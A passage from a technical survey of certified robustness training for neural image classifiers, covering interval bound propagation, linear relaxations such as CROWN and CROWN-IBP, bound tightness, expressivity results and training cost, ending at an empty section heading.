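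A likely explanation is that a randomly initialised network has very wide bounds and therefore a very large loss, and the fastest way to reduce that loss is to shrink the network towards a constant output. A network that ignores its input has intervals of zero width and, with ten equally likely classes, a loss of only about 2.3. If shrinking the network switches off all the ReLUs in a layer, the layers before it get no gradient and training can't recover them.

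The usual remedy has three stages:

1. Train normally for a while, with ε = 0 and κ = 1.
2. Raise ε gradually from 0 to its target, while lowering κ from 1 to its final value.
3. Continue at the target radius with κ fixed.

While ε is small, the intervals are narrow and L_spec is close to the ordinary loss, so the network can learn to classify before the bounds dominate. For CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues used 5,000, 50,000 and 45,000 steps for the three stages, and trained at a radius 10% larger than the test radius. On MNIST they often used a larger difference, such as training at 0.2 to test at 0.1, because this generalised better to new images. Shi and colleagues found that the extra 10% on CIFAR-10 made little difference.

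The schedule is easy to get wrong. When Morawiecki and colleagues raised ε 2.5 times faster than in the original schedule on MNIST, IBP no longer converged. On CIFAR-10 at radius 4/255, IBP stalled even with the original schedule. The error on unchanged images soon fell to about 20%, but for more than 100 epochs (passes through the training data) IBP couldn't certify any test images. In both cases, adding a penalty on the squared width of the intervals in every layer made training stable.

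Shi and colleagues traced the instability to two causes. The first is the growth of the intervals from layer to layer at initialisation. Suppose each neuron in a layer has n inputs and its random weights are symmetric around zero. Its interval width is the sum of n input widths, each multiplied by an absolute weight, and the preceding ReLU halves the average width. Each layer therefore multiplies the average width by

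> (n/2)·E|W|,

where E|W| is the average absolute weight. Standard initialisation methods are designed to keep ordinary signals at a steady size, and in those signals positive and negative terms partly cancel. Interval widths have no negative terms to cancel. With the common Xavier initialisation, the factor is √n/4, which is 6 for a neuron with 576 inputs and 45 for one with 32,768. Over the five hidden layers of CNN7 after the first, the factors multiply to more than 100,000.

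To prevent this growth, Shi and colleagues draw the weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

> σ = √(2π)/n.

The average absolute value of such a weight is σ·√(2/π) = 2/n, so the factor is exactly 1. But these weights are much smaller than usual, which also shrinks the ordinary signals and can hinder learning early in training, while ε is still small.

The second cause is that training switches too many neurons off. A neuron that is off throughout the box outputs zero, so its interval has no width, while neurons that are on or unstable pass their width to the next layer. Turning neurons off is an easy way to tighten the bounds, but a neuron that is off for nearly every image contributes little to classification and gets almost no gradient.

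Batch normalisation counteracts this by subtracting the layer's average from each value before the ReLU and dividing by the standard deviation, so fewer intervals lie entirely below zero. For certified training, Shi and colleagues compute both statistics from the unchanged images and apply the same shift and scaling to both ends of each interval. Without batch normalisation, 90.6% of the ReLUs in CNN7 on CIFAR-10 were off throughout the box, compared with 75.9% when it followed every layer. Earlier work had left it out of some layers, notably the hidden fully connected one.

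Shi and colleagues also add two penalties while ε is rising. The tightness penalty is

> (1/(τm)) · Σ ReLU(τ − D₀/Dᵢ), summed over the m hidden layers,

where D₀ is the average interval width at the input, Dᵢ is the average width at layer i before the ReLU, and τ is 0.5. It takes effect once the intervals in a layer are, on average, more than twice as wide as those at the input. The balance penalty compares neurons that stay on with neurons that stay off, by how much each group contributes to the mean and variance of the layer's interval centres. It applies when one group contributes more than twice as much as the other. The weight of both penalties falls to zero as ε reaches its target.

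These are their results for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, averaged over five runs of 160 epochs:

| Changes to plain IBP | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.92% | 30.57% |
| Batch normalisation after every layer | 46.20% | 32.99% |
| Batch normalisation and new initialisation | 45.41% | 32.37% |
| Batch normalisation and both penalties | 47.55% | 33.66% |
| All of them | 48.28% | 34.42% |

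Batch normalisation accounts for most of the gain. The new initialisation does not help on its own, but it adds almost a point when combined with the penalties. The penalties depend on batch normalisation, because without it training could satisfy the tightness penalty by shrinking the network's outputs. Someone starting from an older implementation should therefore first check that every hidden layer has batch normalisation. The short schedule is also useful in practice, since Gowal and colleagues trained for 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10.

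Theory is little help in choosing a schedule. Wang and colleagues proved that, with high probability, IBP training converges to zero certified error on the training set if the network has one sufficiently wide hidden layer and the radius is sufficiently small. But the largest radius their proof allows shrinks at least as fast as the inverse cube of the number of training images. With 50,000 images, it is far smaller than any radius used in practice. For larger radii, the proof gives no guarantee, however wide the network is.

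### Linear relaxations

A linear relaxation bounds each neuron with linear functions of the previous layer instead of two constants. When two neurons depend on the same input in opposite ways, the terms for that input can cancel later in the calculation.

Linear layers need no approximation, and neither does a ReLU that is on or off throughout the box, because it equals z or 0. That leaves the unstable neurons, whose input z ranges from a negative l to a positive u. The graph of ReLU bends at zero, and the straight line joining its two ends never lies below it:

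> ReLU(z) ≤ λ(z − l), with λ = u/(u − l)

For the lower bound, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid. Two choices are common:

- DeepZ uses α = λ, which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one.
- CROWN uses α = 1 if u is larger than |l|, and α = 0 otherwise. This choice gives the smaller area between the two lines.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that DeepZ is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's relaxation. Wong and Kolter derived theirs from the dual of a linear programme, where any feasible solution gives a valid bound.

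The smallest convex region containing the graph is a triangle, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022) attribute to Ehlers (2017) in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*. The triangle has two lower edges, 0 and z, and using both at once generally requires a linear-programming solver. DeepZ and CROWN each keep a single lower line, so direct substitution is enough.

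This procedure, called back-substitution, starts at the output:

1. Write the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs.
2. Replace each output that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each output that has a negative coefficient with its lower line.
3. Replace each z with its formula in terms of the layer before, and add up the coefficients of each neuron. Opposite effects cancel here.
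4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the input values remain. The margin is now at most p·x + q, for some coefficients p and a constant q.
5. Take the highest value of this expression in the box, which is its value at the centre plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of p.

In the small network, both neurons have l = −1.8 and u = 1.8, so λ = 0.5:

> h1 ≤ 0.5·(x1 + 0.8·x2) + 0.9
>
> h2 ≤ 0.5·(x1 − 0.8·x2) + 0.9
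>
> h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1.8 ≤ 2.8

The x2 terms cancel, as they should. The margin bound is 2.8 − 2.5 = 0.3, which gives a loss of 0.854. This loss is much closer to the true value than the interval result, but it is still above 0.693, so the linear relaxation also fails to prove robustness.

The true maximum of h1 + h2 is 2, and the remaining error of 0.8 comes from the upper lines. At the corner (1, 1), the first neuron's input is 1.8, where its line is exact. The second neuron's input is 0.2, where its line gives 1.0 instead of 0.2. Each line must bound its neuron over the full input range, from −1.8 to 1.8, without using information about the other neuron. Bounding the two neurons together would give h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1, which is exact at the worst point. Such multi-neuron relaxations exist, but Jovanović and colleagues say they require a prohibitive amount of computation.

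The lower lines didn't affect the bound here because both coefficients were positive. They do affect the bound on an output such as h1 − h2, whose true maximum in the same box is 1.6. DeepZ gives a bound of 1.7. CROWN sets α to 0, since u and |l| are equal, and gives 1.8, the same as intervals. Minimising the area around each neuron therefore doesn't always give the tightest final bound, although Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN's bounds are often tighter.

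A linear relaxation can be looser than intervals. Suppose z ranges from −1 to 3 and the margin is −ReLU(z), which is never above 0. Intervals give an upper bound of exactly 0. DeepZ's lower line for the ReLU is λz with λ = 0.75, which reaches −0.75 at z = −1, so its bound on the margin is 0.75. CROWN's lower line is z, which gives a bound of 1.

Intervals can certify more images than linear relaxations on real networks too. Zhang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with IBP and tested it at radius 0.3. Intervals certified 89.32% of the test images, CROWN 34.74%, and Wong and Kolter's relaxation 2.23%. Researchers who call linear relaxations tighter are usually describing networks that have not been trained on intervals. A certifier can compute both bounds and keep the lower one.

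Mirman and his co-authors proposed an intermediate method, hBox, which is never looser than IBP. It bounds unstable neurons by the constants 0 and u but keeps the exact linear formulas everywhere else. Both neurons in the small network are unstable, so hBox gives 3.6 again.

### CROWN-IBP

The lines for an unstable neuron depend on its l and u, so a certifier must bound every hidden neuron before it can bound the margins. CROWN computes these bounds by treating each hidden neuron as an output and back-substituting from it to the input. This is too slow to repeat at every training step for a network with tens of thousands of hidden neurons.

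Zhang and colleagues introduced CROWN-IBP, which computes the hidden bounds in a single IBP pass and runs back-substitution only for the margins, of which a ten-class problem has nine. The hidden intervals are usually wider than CROWN's, so the bounding lines are usually looser, but opposite effects can still cancel during back-substitution. The small network has only one hidden layer, where intervals are exact, so CROWN-IBP gives the same margin bound of 0.3 as the full linear relaxation.

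During training, Zhang and colleagues blend this bound with the one from IBP:

> v̄ = (1 − β)·v̄(IBP) + β·v̄(CROWN-IBP)

A weighted average of two valid upper bounds is also a valid upper bound, so L_spec stays sound for any β between 0 and 1. In the small network, β = 0.5 gives a margin bound of 0.7. Training starts with β = 1 and lowers it to 0 while ε rises. The linear pass therefore contributes most early in training, when interval bounds tend to be loosest, and the last stage uses only interval bounds.

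For CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout training. Jovanović and colleagues call this version CROWN-IBP (R) to distinguish it from the version that ends in IBP. Comparing published CROWN-IBP results requires checking which version each one used.

On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, with L_fit left out of both losses, the version of CROWN-IBP that ends in IBP reached 33.06% certified accuracy and 45.98% natural accuracy, compared with 28.78% and 40.59% for plain IBP. But Shi and colleagues found almost no difference in certified accuracy once batch normalisation followed every layer. In their 160-epoch runs, CROWN-IBP without loss fusion (a time-saving shortcut) reached 33.07%, and plain IBP reached 32.99%. Much of CROWN-IBP's original advantage may therefore have come from a more stable start to training, which batch normalisation can provide without the extra linear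 pass.

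## Why a network trained on a loose bound makes it tight

A certifier's margin bound equals the true worst margin plus an error, and the size of the error depends on the weights. Training can therefore lower the bound by lowering the error, and it does so wherever that is easier than making the network more robust. In the interval update in the previous section, half of the improvement in the bound came from shrinking weights that don't affect the true worst case. Over a whole training run, the same process can make a useless bound almost exact, but it can also shrink weights the network needs for classification.

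### What each gradient does to one weight

Take the two-neuron network again, with margin v = h1 + h2 − 2.5, and let training change only the weight a on x2, which starts at 0.8 and stays between 0 and 1:

> h1 = ReLU(x1 + a·x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − a·x2)

At the worst corner, (1, 1), the neurons output 1 + a and 1 − a, which add up to 2 whatever a is. Each neuron can reach 1 + a on its own, so intervals bound the sum by 2 + 2a. In the linear relaxation, each neuron's input ranges from −(1 + a) to 1 + a, so both upper lines have slope 0.5 and the x2 terms cancel:

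> h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 + a ≤ 2 + a

| Value used in training | h1 + h2 | Derivative with respect to a | Proves robustness if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack at (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | never |
| Linear bound | 2 + a | 1 | a < 0.5 |
| Interval bound | 2 + 2a | 2 | a < 0.25 |

The attack finds the true worst case, which doesn't depend on *a*, so adversarial training leaves *a* at 0.8, where neither bound can certify the network.

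Interval training with a learning rate of 0.1 moves a from 0.8 to 0.65, 0.51, 0.39, 0.27 and 0.17. After these five steps, the interval bound on the margin has fallen from 1.1 to −0.16, which proves robustness. The true worst margin is still −0.5, so the network is exactly as robust on this box as before. Training on the linear bound takes six steps to reach its threshold of a = 0.5, even though a starts closer to that threshold, because the gradient is less than half as large.

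Training changes a only because of the error in the bound. A relaxation that bounded the two neurons together would give exactly 2 for every a, so training on it would not change a.

Shrinking a makes the network use x2 less. The output depends on x2 only where |x1| < a·|x2|, because elsewhere either both neurons are on and x2 cancels, or both are off. This region covers 40% of the box at a = 0.8, 25% at a = 0.5 and 12.5% at a = 0.25. The original network gives h1 + h2 = 0.8 at (0, 1) and 0 at (0, 0). With a = 0, it gives 0 at both, so its output no longer distinguishes them. This does no harm if x2 is irrelevant to the class. If x2 is relevant, the ordinary loss on unchanged inputs pushes a back up, and training ends at a value that balances this loss against the bound.

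The compromise depends on the perturbation radius. In a box of radius ε around the origin, the exact maximum is 2ε and the interval bound is 2ε + 2aε, so the bound's derivative with respect to a is 2ε. At a quarter of the radius, the pressure to reduce a is a quarter as strong, while x2 remains just as useful for ordinary classification. So we should expect interval bounds to remain looser after training at a small radius.

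### Interval bounds against an exact solver

Gowal and colleagues measured how many certificates interval bounds still missed after interval training. They counted the test images that the bounds couldn't certify, then ran an exact solver based on mixed-integer programming (MIP) on the same networks. One of their datasets, SVHN, contains photographs of house numbers.

| Images and radius | Not certified by intervals | Not certified by the MIP solver | Difference |
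|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% | 0.69 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% | 0.05 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% | 0.16 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% | 0.13 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% | 1.75 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% | 5.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% | 0.48 |

On MNIST at radius 0.3, the solver certified only 16 more images out of 10,000 than intervals did. On CIFAR-10, it certified 48 more at 8/255 but 590 more at 2/255. The true differences may be larger, because the solver had a time limit and unresolved images counted as failures. On both datasets, the difference is largest at the smallest radius, as the calculation with 2ε suggests.

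Gowal and colleagues also trained a small network on 13 points in a plane and plotted its interval box during training, next to outputs sampled densely from the true range. The box started out much too large and gradually shrank toward the samples. They concluded that tight bounds don't require a tight relaxation during training, because the network can adapt to a loose one.

The network adapts to the specific bound used in training. On the interval-trained MNIST network in the previous section, intervals certified far more images than CROWN did. Interval training doesn't penalize errors that arise only in a linear relaxation, such as a lower line that falls below zero even though a ReLU's output is never negative.

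Certified error rates only compare yes-or-no decisions. An interval bound can be several times too wide and still lead to the right decision if the true class's score is far enough above the others. The convergence theorem of Wang and colleagues is also limited to decisions. It implies that, for a very wide network and a tiny radius, interval certificates on the training set eventually agree with true robustness, but not that the intervals become exact.

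### Propagation tightness

In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao and colleagues measure the width of the bounds directly. They start with a network that has no activation functions, only weight matrices W1 and W2. For an input box of radius ε, the smallest box that contains all the outputs and the box that IBP computes have these radii:

> smallest box: |W2·W1|·ε
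>
> IBP: |W2|·|W1|·ε

IBP takes the absolute values of the weight matrices before multiplying them, so terms with opposite signs can no longer cancel. Propagation tightness, τ, is the radius of the exact interval divided by the radius of the IBP interval. It equals 1 when the IBP interval is exact and is close to 0 when the IBP interval is far too wide.

For a ReLU network, Mao and colleagues calculate the tightness τ near a given input, using only the neurons that are on at that input. In the small network with both neurons on, the combined weights on (x1, x2) are (2, 0), while IBP uses (2, 2a), so τ = 2/(2 + 2a) = 1/(1 + a). This is 0.56 at a = 0.8, 0.8 at a = 0.25 and 1 at a = 0. The local value is an approximation for larger boxes, where neurons can switch on or off. On a small MNIST network, it differed from the exact tightness by at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and by 2.2% at 0.1.

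Mao and colleagues also prove exactly when a network of two weight matrices has τ = 1 for every input box. Each path from an input to an output passes through one hidden neuron and contributes the product of the two weights along it. Intervals are exact if and only if, for each pair of input and output, no two of these products have opposite signs. In the small network, the products for x1 are both 1, but those for x2 are a and −a, so the condition holds only if a = 0.

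This condition is very restrictive in a network with many outputs. Suppose that none of the weights are zero and that one pixel raises the scores of both "cat" and "dog". A second pixel must then either raise both scores or lower both, but a classifier needs pixels that raise one score and lower the other to separate the two classes. With d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free to choose, or 199 out of 10,000 for d = 100. Setting weights to zero avoids the restriction, but then the network loses those connections.

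Some architectures avoid conflicting signs by design. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studies models such as Mamba, which read a sequence while updating a fixed-size state. At each step, Mamba multiplies each entry of the state by its own number between 0 and 1. Once intervals have bounded these multipliers and the new inputs, repeating the step adds no further error. If the update rotates the state instead, intervals can fail badly. In one example, the true state shrinks by 15% per step while the error in the interval bounds grows by 20%.

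Ordinary networks have to become tight through training. For linear networks, Mao and colleagues prove that reducing the part of the interval loss caused by the box does not, to first order, lower the tightness τ. Their proof assumes that weight changes affect the true radius proportionally much less than the interval radius. This may not hold throughout a real training run, so measurements are more informative. The table gives results for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. IBP-R adds a weak interval penalty to adversarial training, and SABR computes interval bounds for a smaller box around an attacked input.

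| Training | Radius | Tightness | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

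At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the interval radius is about a thousand times too large for the PGD-trained network but only about 25% too large for the IBP-trained one. Natural accuracy falls as tightness rises at both perturbation radii. The accuracies for IBP-R come from its original paper, so small differences from the other rows may not mean much.

### Width and depth

Before training, interval bounds are very loose in any large network. With random normal weights and one hidden layer of n neurons between two weight matrices, τ is about √(π/2n), which is 0.056 for 500 neurons. Each further pair of weight matrices multiplies the upper limit on τ by roughly the same factor, so tightness falls exponentially with depth but only as the inverse square root of width. Multiplying all the weights by a constant scales both radii by the same factor and leaves τ unchanged, so the smaller initial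 weights of Shi and colleagues stop the intervals from growing from layer to layer but don't make them tighter relative to the true range.

Width also helps after training, because passing a box through a narrow layer enlarges it. Suppose the data vary in only k directions. One linear layer can compress the inputs to k numbers and a second can restore every data point exactly, but they can't do the same for a box. For k = 100 and a much larger number of inputs, with the directions chosen at random, the smallest box around the output has on average about 8 times the original radius, and the box computed by propagating intervals layer by layer has about 64 times.

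Mao and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional networks trained with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. When they varied the depth from 3 to 13 layers, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at 7 layers. Beyond that, tightness rose and accuracy fell, which suggests that the deeper networks needed more of their capacity to keep the bounds tight. Widening the network from half to 16 times the usual width kept raising training accuracy, with diminishing gains.

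Doubling the width of CNN7 changed IBP's certified accuracy on test images only slightly, raising it from 55.85% to 56.18% at 2/255 and lowering it from 34.17% to 33.98% at 8/255. For someone with computing power to spare, a wider network is a better choice than a deeper one, but width alone won't recover the accuracy lost to interval training.

### More regularisation than robustness requires

Regularisation is any pressure that restricts what a network can learn. Some restriction is unavoidable, since a robust network has to ignore small changes that an ordinary network might use. Interval training restricts the network further. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CTBENCH reports a certified accuracy of 55.99% and an adversarial accuracy of 56.10% for the IBP-trained network. A better verifier could certify almost no additional images, because attacks already break nearly every image without a certificate.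 The network trained on a mixture of attack and interval losses, described in the first section, has the same architecture and a certified accuracy of 64.41%. Compared with that mixture, IBP training therefore lowered true robust accuracy by at least eight points. It also lowered natural accuracy by 11 points.

In the same paper, Mao and colleagues compared tightness with certified accuracy across six certified training methods. At the small radii (0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10), the networks with better certified accuracy consistently had lower tightness, and the best had a tightness close to zero. The trend doesn't hold at even lower tightness, because PGD-trained networks are looser still and have almost no certificates. Training therefore has to tighten the bounds somewhat, but much less than IBP does.

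At the large radii (0.3 and 8/255), the relation no longer holds. Networks with similar tightness can differ considerably in certified accuracy, and the loosest network isn't necessarily the best. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the mixed loss improves on IBP's natural accuracy by almost six points (54.28% against 48.51%), but its certified accuracy is only 0.13 points higher (35.41% against 35.28%).

A likely explanation is that researchers certify the finished networks with branch and bound, which can make up for loose bounds when few neurons are unstable. A larger box tends to make more neurons unstable, so tight bounds matter more.

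Inactive neurons are a less reliable sign of over-regularisation. Shi and colleagues blamed them for some of the instability of IBP training. Mao and colleagues counted the neurons that were active on unperturbed MNIST images. At radius 0.1, the mixed loss and TAPS, a method that uses intervals in the early layers and an attack in the later ones, both left fewer neurons active than IBP did, yet both had higher natural and certified accuracy. At radius 0.3, they kept more neurons active than IBP. A low count alone is therefore no reason to discard a network. It matters more whether the network can keep neurons active when the task requires them, and on CIFAR-10 none of the certified methods did this at the larger radius.

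### Do accurate networks with tight bounds exist?

IBP training lowers accuracy, possibly because accurate networks with tight interval bounds don't exist, or because training fails to find them. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that such networks exist. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance δ, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are within δ of the function's true range on every box in the region.

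This is possible because different networks can compute the same function and have very different interval bounds. For example, these two expressions are equal for every x:

> ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))
>
> 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

For x between 0 and 2, the true range of both expressions is 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic gives exactly this range for the first expression, but gives −1 to 2 for the second. Training could therefore tighten a bound by rearranging a network without changing the function it computes.

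In the small network, one extra neuron is enough to make the interval bound tight. The sum s = h1 + h2 never exceeds 2 on the box, so replacing it with 2 − ReLU(2 − s) changes nothing there. The interval upper bound is then exactly 2 for any a, and the network still uses x2. But the cap also applies outside the box, where it would stop the network from ever predicting the other class. Choosing the number 2 also requires knowing the true maximum, which verification is supposed to find.

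The general construction divides the function's height into thin slices and builds each slice from local bumps on a grid. It caps each slice separately instead of applying one global cap, so a slice's interval error can't exceed its height. With 3,072 inputs, a grid with two cells along each input dimension has 2^3072 cells. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a network of practical size exists, and Baader and colleagues say it provides no training method. They conclude that if certified training can't match the accuracy of an existing network, either the new network is too small or the optimiser has failed. That is true but of little practical help, because every network anyone can build could be too small.

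*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to many other activation functions. According to *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021), it also shows that converting an arbitrary network into a form suited to intervals is NP-hard.

Mirman and colleagues also prove two limits. One concerns three points on a line with alternating classes, where the intervals around the points grow until they almost touch. No ReLU network of any size allows interval analysis to certify all such intervals. Mirman and colleagues present this as an explanation for the accuracy gap in practice, which seems too strong, because the approximation theorem guarantees a network that interval analysis can certify if the intervals leave any fixed gap between classes.

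Their other result holds even with gaps, but only for networks with one hidden layer. If the points are 2 apart and the required radius is α, no such network can certify ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more alternating points. At a radius of 0.5, the limit rules out nine or more points. One hidden layer is always enough to classify the points robustly if no interval proof is required. Interval training therefore needs depth as well as width, although CNN7 is much deeper than the networks this theorem covers.

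### What tighter relaxations could change

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, ask which piecewise linear functions can be written as a network that a given relaxation bounds exactly on every box. For functions of one input, such a network exists under interval bounds for every monotone function, but not for some convex functions, such as |x|. Under linear relaxations, one exists for every monotone and every convex function.

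The failure on |x| also applies to the two-neuron network, because h1 + h2 equals a·|x2| when x1 is fixed at 0. Unless a is zero, no rearrangement of the network can make its interval bounds exact on every box.

With two or more inputs, every relaxation that treats neurons separately fails on some very simple functions. One is the larger of two numbers, which a network can compute as

> max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

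For x and y between 0 and 1, the largest value of max(x, y) is 1, but the triangle relaxation, the tightest that treats neurons separately, gives an upper bound of 1.5. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network computing max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds on every box. They show that near a point where x = y, any such network can be replaced by one with a single ReLU whose triangle bounds are at least as tight but still not exact.

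This result is a limited obstacle to training, because a certificate requires only that the margin bound be negative on the boxes around actual data, and a bound can be slightly too high and still be negative. Tighter relaxations also leave more networks to choose from, which matters more for training. For a convex function of one input with n linear pieces, one of the linear relaxations is exact for only one network of a standard form, while the triangle relaxation is exact for all 2^(n−1) ways of choosing the directions in which the neurons switch on. Baader and colleagues therefore expect tighter relaxations to produce better networks, if someone solves the optimisation problems they cause.

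Relaxations that bound several neurons together remove some of the remaining error. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) get exactly 1 for max(x, y) by bounding the ReLU jointly with y. But they prove that no fixed convex relaxation is exact for every network, even if it handles all the neurons in a layer together, and that the error can be arbitrarily large. So a tighter relaxation can reduce the pressure on weights like *a*, but it can't eliminate it for every network.

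Mao and colleagues also show that, for any piecewise linear function and any fixed input region, some network has exact multi-neuron bounds, and they present this as an advantage over relaxations that treat neurons separately. Their proof caps the output at its exact minimum and maximum on that region. For a fixed region, the same cap makes even interval bounds exact, as it did for the upper bound of the small network, so this theorem is weak evidence for choosing one relaxation over another. The result for max(x, y) is better evidence because it needs no cap. They suggest that training on multi-neuron relaxations may work better than current methods, but leave practical algorithms to future work.

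## What each certifier costs inside the training loop

Every weight update changes the bounds, so certified training has to compute a new bound for an image each time it uses that image, and then differentiate the bound with respect to the weights. A certifier that takes one second per image is fast enough to check a finished network but usually far too slow to train one.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 160 epochs require 8 million bounds. Computing them one after another would take about 93 days at one second each, and about 250 years at 1,000 seconds each, which is the verifier's time limit per test image in the CTBENCH experiments. Mao and colleagues completed an IBP training run at radius 2/255 in about 3 hours and 20 minutes on one graphics card, or 1.5 milliseconds per image, including the weight updates.

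More hardware helps only up to a point, because the images in a batch can run in parallel but the next batch has to wait for the weight update. With 128 images per batch, 160 epochs take about 62,500 updates. Even with a separate machine for every image in the batch, the run would take 17 hours at one second per image and two years at 1,000 seconds. Branch and bound finishes easy images well before the time limit, but mainly on networks that training has already made easy to verify.

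### Intervals against attacks

An ordinary training step, a forward and a backward pass on one batch, takes time T. Each attack step also needs a forward and a backward pass, so training with PGD takes about (M + 1)T per batch, where M is the total number of attack steps across all restarts. IBP computes two numbers per neuron instead of one, so it takes about 2T.

The table compares such estimates from Mao and colleagues with the training times they measured on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. Their attacks in those runs used eight steps and three restarts, so M is 24. SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP all combine an attack with interval bounds. MTL-IBP is the mixed loss that earlier sections compared with IBP on accuracy.

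| Training | Estimated cost per batch | Estimate relative to IBP | Measured time | Measured time relative to IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2T | 1 | 12,000 s | 1 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 4T | 2 | 27,000 s | 2.3 |
| PGD | (M + 1)T | 12.5 | 28,000 s | 2.3 |
| SABR | (M + 2)T | 13 | 24,000 s | 2.0 |
| MTL-IBP | (M + 2)T | 13 | 36,000 s | 3.0 |
| TAPS | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) | depends on t | 110,000 s | 9.2 |

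In the formula for TAPS, K is the number of classes and t is the part of T spent on the early layers, which TAPS bounds with intervals. TAPS runs a separate attack on the remaining layers for every class, so its running time grows with K. The time also depends on where the network is split. At radius 8/255, where the attacked part had one ReLU layer instead of five, TAPS took only three times as long as IBP.

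The estimate is about right for CROWN-IBP but far too high for the methods that use attacks. One reason may be that an attack step doesn't need the gradients of the weights, which account for roughly a third of the work in an ordinary step. Fixed overhead such as loading images also brings the ratios closer to 1. But neither explains why SABR finished sooner than PGD, even though SABR's estimate includes the same attack plus an interval pass, or why MTL-IBP took 50% longer than SABR even though their estimates are the same. Differences of this size probably come more from the implementation than from the method.

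IBP was faster than PGD in all five settings tested. PGD took from 1.5 times as long as IBP on TinyImageNet, where the attack used one step with three restarts, to 7 times as long on MNIST at radius 0.1, where it used ten steps with three restarts. A compute budget that covers multi-step adversarial training is therefore enough for IBP. CROWN-IBP was also no slower than PGD except on TinyImageNet, where it took twice as long. Only an attack with one step and no restarts should be about as fast as IBP, since both have an estimated running time of 2T.

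The comparison was similar in 2018. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch for ordinary training, 3.5 for IBP and 8.5 for seven-step PGD. The formula gives 12 seconds for PGD if each attack step computes the weight gradients, and 8.5 if it skips them. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) designed the linear relaxation in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* to be fast, but it took two minutes per epoch, 80 times as long as ordinary training.

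### Why bounding every neuron is so expensive

The difference comes from the hidden neurons, because a full linear relaxation such as CROWN back-substitutes from every one of them to the input.

Take a fully connected network with L layers, n neurons in each hidden layer and n_L classes. An ordinary forward pass takes about n² multiplications per layer, or Ln² in total. Back-substitution from one neuron in layer m carries a row of n coefficients back through m − 1 weight matrices, at a cost of n² each time. Layer m has n neurons, so bounding all of them takes (m − 1)n³ multiplications. Adding up the hidden layers and then the margins gives

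> ½(L − 1)(L − 2)·n³ + (L − 1)·n_L·n².

Zhang and colleagues write this as O(Ln²(Ln + n_L)), which matches the sum up to constant factors. Full CROWN therefore requires computation on the order of Ln forward passes. CROWN-IBP computes the hidden bounds with interval arithmetic, which removes the n³ term and leaves O(Ln²·n_L), or about n_L forward passes.

For a network with seven layers, 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer and ten classes, a forward pass takes about 7 million multiplications. CROWN takes 60 million to bound the margins and 15 billion to bound the hidden neurons. Per image, full CROWN therefore requires as much computation as more than 2,000 forward passes, CROWN-IBP as much as about 11, and IBP as much as two. Making the hidden layers ten times wider multiplies the computation by 100 for IBP and by 1,000 for full CROWN.

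Memory is also a problem, because training has to store intermediate results until it has computed the gradients. In the same example, the hidden bounds produce 15 million coefficients per image, even counting only one side of each bound. At four bytes each, that is 60 megabytes per image and 7.7 gigabytes for a batch of 128. IBP stores two numbers per image for each of 6,000 hidden neurons, or about 6 megabytes for the whole batch.

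Convolutional layers need fewer multiplications because most of their weights are zero or shared, but full CROWN can't easily take advantage of this. Zhang and colleagues note that graphics cards have no efficient operation for multiplying two convolutional layers together, so existing programs either write out the layers as full matrices or use sparse matrices, which are slow. CROWN-IBP avoids the problem by starting from the small last layer and passing a few rows back through standard transposed convolutions.

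*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that works forwards, expressing each neuron's bounds as linear functions of the input and updating them layer by layer. This doesn't help with images, because the computation it needs grows with the number of input values, and CIFAR-10 has 3,072 per image but only ten classes.

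### Random projections

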